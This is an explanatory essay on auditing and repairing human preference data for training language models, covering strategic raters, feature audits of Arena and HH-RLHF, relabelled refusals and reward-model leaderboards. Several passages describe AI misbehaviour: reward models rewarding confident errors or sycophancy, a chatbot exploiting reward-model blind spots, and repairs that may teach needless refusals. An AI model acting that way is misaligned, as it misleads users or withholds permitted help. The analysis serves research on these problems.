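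Separate models also can't settle a decision that affects several people. Patients waiting for a kidney can't each have their own allocation rule, and a user who wants help hurting someone else shouldn't be the only person whose preferences count.

### When raters know their votes steer the model

Raters who care how a model behaves may vote strategically. In the example with three answers, B has the most total wins although 60% of raters prefer A. If more than a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls below A's 1.2 and A wins. Peer prediction may not prevent this, since a rater may care more about the model than about the payment.

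A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for diverse raters, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. One of its examples has two raters, and we can imagine that the first values only detail and the second only warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A gives the higher total benefit, 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater gets nothing.

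Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no reason to tell such lies, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each rater values each feature, then taking the median across raters. If five raters weight detail at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median and the mean are both 3. If the last rater claims 50 instead, the mean jumps to 12 but the median stays at 3. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across the plausible medians. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but quadrupling the number of comparisons from each rater halves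 the limit on that gain.

This guarantee assumes that the features are known and that the developer can adjust each one independently. It may fail if, for instance, more detail always makes answers longer. A minority's preferences can also have no effect on the median. If 60% of raters give a feature no weight, the median weight is zero however much the other 40% care about it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study two other strategyproof rules. One holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only which side each person takes, so exaggerating doesn't help. The other, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Both could impose a mild majority preference on a minority that cares intensely, and the loss from random dictatorship has no limit in the worst case. In tests on four datasets about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley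 problems and chatbot answers, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible benefit.

Other researchers have proposed payment rules, often based on a standard method from economics that charges people for the effect their reports have on everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

Random dictatorship keeps people honest only if the organiser fixes each person's chance of selection before seeing any ratings. Shares taken from a census meet this condition. Reliability weights estimated from the ratings don't, because a rater can gain influence by copying the consensus. Neither do protective weights, which a rater can increase by exaggerating a loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights, but point out that choosing raters for ordinary RLHF already sets them.

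## Auditing and repairing preference datasets

A model learns only from the finished dataset, however the organiser weights the raters, so an auditor can examine which features the dataset rewards without knowing who the raters were. Style control does this for features chosen in advance, such as length. Movva and colleagues developed a method that also finds the features, and used it to measure how much Arena's voters dislike refusals.

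### From two answers to a list of features

The method has four stages:

1. Turn both answers in a pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. The result describes how the two answers differ.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a short list of features. The researchers allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in any one pair. A feature is positive if answer A has more of it and negative if answer B does.
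3. Describe each feature in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and proposes a phrase such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then marks which answer fits the phrase better in 300 other pairs. If its marks don't correlate significantly with the feature, the researchers drop the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 survive.
4. Estimate how each feature relates to winning, with length held fixed.

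The last stage fits the formula

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γ(L_A - L_B))

where z is the strength of the feature, L is an answer's length in words and α is a constant. A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to beat answers of the same length with less of it.

The first three stages use no votes, so a developer can run them before paying any raters to check that the answers differ in the ways the raters are supposed to judge.

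The researchers report each result as a change in win rate, comparing pairs in which answer A has more of the feature with pairs in which answer B does. The 31-point penalty for refusing on Arena therefore means that the refusing answer wins about 34.5% of the time and the other answer about 65.5%, not that refusing lowers the win rate from 50% to 19%. The penalty is about 111 Elo points.

To check the features, Movva and colleagues compared them with annotators' written reasons for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment. An AI judge matched at least one of the four active features to the written reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

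They also measured how well the features predict votes. The features achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. An auditor can therefore explain most of what a reward model learns from these Arena votes, but much less of what it learns from HH-RLHF.

The method is also poorly suited to finding factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. If raters reward confident mistakes, this audit may show only that they like direct answers.

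### What seven datasets reward

The researchers applied the method to Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments and two other training datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | -31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 | 45% |
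| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | -14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | -14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | -14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | -8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | -34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

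Arena's votes favour compliance and HH-RLHF's labels favour refusal, at least for violent and illegal requests. Many of the HH-RLHF labels were made by reversing red teamers' choices. A flippant joke raises an answer's predicted win rate on Arena and Reddit but lowers it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several datasets to train one model, so they may be training it on contradictory preferences.

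The result for sustainability shows why a correlation is weak evidence of what raters value. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. The examples suggest that sustainability was off topic. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment.

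A reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when the question is about sustainability. The researchers point out that a model can learn from a feature even if that feature didn't cause the raters' choices. The audit is therefore better evidence of what a model might learn than of why people voted as they did.

### Relabelling the refusals

In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one answer typically refuses a toxic request and the other complies. Voters almost always chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature and swapped the winner and loser in each. They then trained a reward model on the changed votes, starting from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

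The repaired model scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, up from 8.9% for the original model. Guessing would score 25%. The 37% gain that the paper reports is in percentage points. The repaired model's accuracy on other skills stayed within the original model's margin of error, which rules out a large loss but not a small one.

The rule selects pairs by the strength of a feature, without judging each request separately. One published example is a request for a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote the interview and the other refused. The rule treats the refusal as the better answer, although many people would call the request tasteless rather than dangerous. Researchers could test whether the repair also teaches a model to prefer needless refusals by using harmless requests that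 sound dangerous.

The auditor chooses which preferences to correct. Movva and colleagues overruled voters who disliked refusals but did not correct the preference for headings and lists, although both are strong patterns in the same votes. They made this choice for safety reasons, which can't be inferred from the votes.

This choice also affects rankings. When the researchers recalculated Arena scores with the 1,000 swapped votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Moving an evenly matched model by 50 points requires reversing about 7% of its votes, so the recalculation must have used relatively few votes per model. An auditor would have to reverse many more votes to shift the live leaderboard as much. If an organiser publishes the original and adjusted rankings side by side, readers can see how much the rankings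 depend on the auditor's judgment.

### Weights for individual annotators

Relabelling makes the same correction for everyone, which is a poor way to handle a legitimate difference in taste. Community Alignment includes a code for each annotator, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate a separate weight β_a for each annotator a:

P(a prefers A) = σ(α + β_a z + γ(L_A - L_B)), with β_a ~ N(β, τ²)

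Annotators differed most in their preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. The average weight (β) was -0.37, so most people preferred lists, but τ, which measures how much annotators differ, was 0.42, nearly twice the value for any other feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

They then tested whether learning this one taste helps predict a person's choices. They fitted a shared model to the less active half of the annotators, then used up to 16 conversations from each of the more active ones to adjust only the weight for paragraphs. This improved predictions of the person's other choices by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method needs little data and lets the developer personalise formatting without also personalising political content.

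Movva and colleagues also used the codes to compare groups. The preference for paragraphs varied significantly with age, education and gender, and the reaction to sustainability varied with country and politics. They report the significance of these differences but not their size, and in a dataset this large, even a slight difference can be statistically significant.

### Preferences as written principles

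Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses written principles to judge a model's answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with people's choices and looks for a short list of principles that would lead an AI judge to make the same choices.

A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as selecting the more polite answer. The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. The language model then applies each principle to the dataset, and the researchers count how often its choice matches the recorded winner. They discard principles that lead the model to the loser more often than the winner or that apply to less than 10% of pairs, and keep the best few.

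They tested this on AlpacaEval pairs that people had judged, but reversed every label. A language model's choices already match many ordinary human preferences, so agreement with the original labels would not show that the principles had changed its choices. They derived principles from 324 pairs and tested GPT-4o on another 324. It agreed with the reversed labels 61% of the time with the principles and 34% without them. Without the principles, it therefore agreed with the original labels 66% of the time, so the principles brought it almost as close to the reversed preferences as it normally comes to the real ones.

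However, the same principles can have different effects on different models. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo was given principles that had worked for GPT-4o and did no better than chance on the reversed labels. Findeis and colleagues also describe the principles as "lossy" and not unique. Another list might reproduce the choices equally well, so the list doesn't prove what the raters had in mind.

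Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the ten leading features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from the other. None of the principles mentioned Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. But 21 principles still added information in a regression that included both sets, and the principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF. An auditor could reasonably use both methods, especially since the developers of one ran the comparison.

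### Training on counterexamples

A developer can add new pairs that discourage a bias instead of changing existing labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features in their study of raters and reward models. For each feature, such as jargon, they looked for training pairs in which neither answer had it. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, then paired the rewritten answer with the original winner. They further trained existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. Nobody judged the rewritten answers, because each new pair kept the original pair's label.

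The method is called counterfactual data augmentation. On average, it reduced reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The results differed greatly between features (all changes are in percentage points):

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the answer with more of it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
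| Vagueness | -29.8 | -22.7 | -36.0 to -9.4 |
| Jargon | -25.8 | -17.0 | -31.1 to -2.9 |
| Length | -15.2 | -3.4 | -17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | -7.9 | +3.8 | -11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | -10.0 | +4.7 | -5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically significant, and three of the researchers made the human judgments of vagueness.

Structure and sycophancy may have got worse because the new pairs penalised both features when there was no excess to correct. The reward models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and agreeable answers slightly less often. A developer should therefore measure how much people like a feature before training a model to avoid it.

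The average gap between how often models and people chose the answer with the feature fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but disagreement fell by only about a sixth. This can happen because a model can match people's overall rate without making the same choices. If people and a model each choose the jargon version in 20 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, they disagree on 40.

The researchers also combined the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness. The reward models then chose the longer answer 45% of the time, down from 60%, while people chose it 34% of the time. Average scores on RewardBench, which predates the test Movva and colleagues used, fell by about 0.9%.

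### A reward model that votes

Any bias left in a dataset can carry over to a reward model that replaces the raters. Arena's *AutoEval scores* describes a system that ranks a new model before enough people have voted on it. Arena trains a reward model on millions of votes, takes real prompts and answers from its live battles, and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that the new model wins. Arena combines these artificial votes with human votes on other models and calculates a score in the usual way. It labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes arrive.

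In a test, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at more than 0.98. When two models' true scores were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time, and when the gap was more than 15 points, it ranked them correctly every time.

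This is good evidence that AutoEval predicts Arena's voters, but not that the voters are right. If voters miss errors in confident answers, a reward model trained on their votes can learn to reward confidence, and later voters will agree with it because they miss the same errors. Correcting the reward model would then lower its correlation with the votes. AutoEval also takes its prompts from Arena's visitors, so any bias in which prompts they submit can carry over, along with the voters' tastes.

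A reward model can also have its own biases. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models systematically score certain AI models' answers too high, and used Arena's scores to correct this. The correction can bring a reward model closer to Arena's voters, but it can't remove a bias that the voters share.

A reward model is easier to test than a crowd of raters. Arena could have the model score thousands of pairs of answers that differ only in padding, or in whether a confidently stated claim is true, and publish how the scores change. It could then compare the results with human judgments of a sample of the same pairs.

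### Tests on labels, reward models and chatbots

Researchers have tested these repairs at different stages of training:

| Repair | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|
| Written principles | Whether an AI judge reproduces the labels |
| Separate weights for annotators | Predictions of the annotators' other choices |
| Relabelling refusals | A newly trained reward model and recalculated Arena scores |
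| Counterfactual augmentation | Four reward models with further training |

Filtering out inconsistent raters has even weaker support, since the study that proposed it measured only changes in simulated majority votes. None of these tests shows how a chatbot behaves after training on the repaired data. A reward model may get more test questions right and still give high scores to some strange answers that the test doesn't include. A chatbot trained to maximise its scores could learn to produce those answers.

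LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a fuller test from 2024. The team used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 128,000 answers to 8,000 prompts, then selected the highest-scoring answers according to each of nine reward models. They trained a separate version of Llama on each set of selected answers and collected 12,190 human votes on these versions in Arena.

Researchers could test a repair in the same way, by training one chatbot on the original data and another on the repaired data. But Arena's voters would be the wrong judges of the relabelled refusals, because they would probably penalise the safer chatbot for refusing, which is the preference the repair was meant to overrule. The researchers would need judges with explicit safety instructions, and ordinary users to check whether the chatbot had become less helpful.

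### What a dataset should publish

An outsider can repeat these audits only if the developer publishes enough of the data. Text and labels are sufficient to find features of winning answers, but other checks need more:

| What to publish | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| Prompts, both answers and the models that wrote them | Find which differences the raters could judge, and which models they favoured |
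| The original click and the exact instructions | Tell a vote for the better answer from a vote for the more harmful one |
| An anonymous code for each rater | Estimate individual tastes and reliability |
| Recruitment method, pay and broad background | Compare the pool with the target population and reweight it |
| Repeated items and several raters per item | Separate unstable answers from stable disagreement |
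| Left or right position, time, ties and skipped items | Look for position bias, fatigue and selective voting |
| Written reasons, at least for a sample | Check whether a statistical pattern matches what raters say |
| Every filter and relabelling rule, with the original labels | Undo the repair or apply a different one |

Community Alignment shows that much of this is possible. It includes annotator codes, backgrounds and, for some choices, written reasons. Movva and colleagues needed all three for their checks.

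Publishing data on individual raters can threaten their privacy, because someone's country, age, politics and written opinions may identify them even without a name. A developer can publish only broad categories and give auditors access to the detailed records under an agreement. The original labels rarely add to this risk, and if a developer publishes only the repaired ones, nobody else can tell which preferences came from the raters and which from the auditor.
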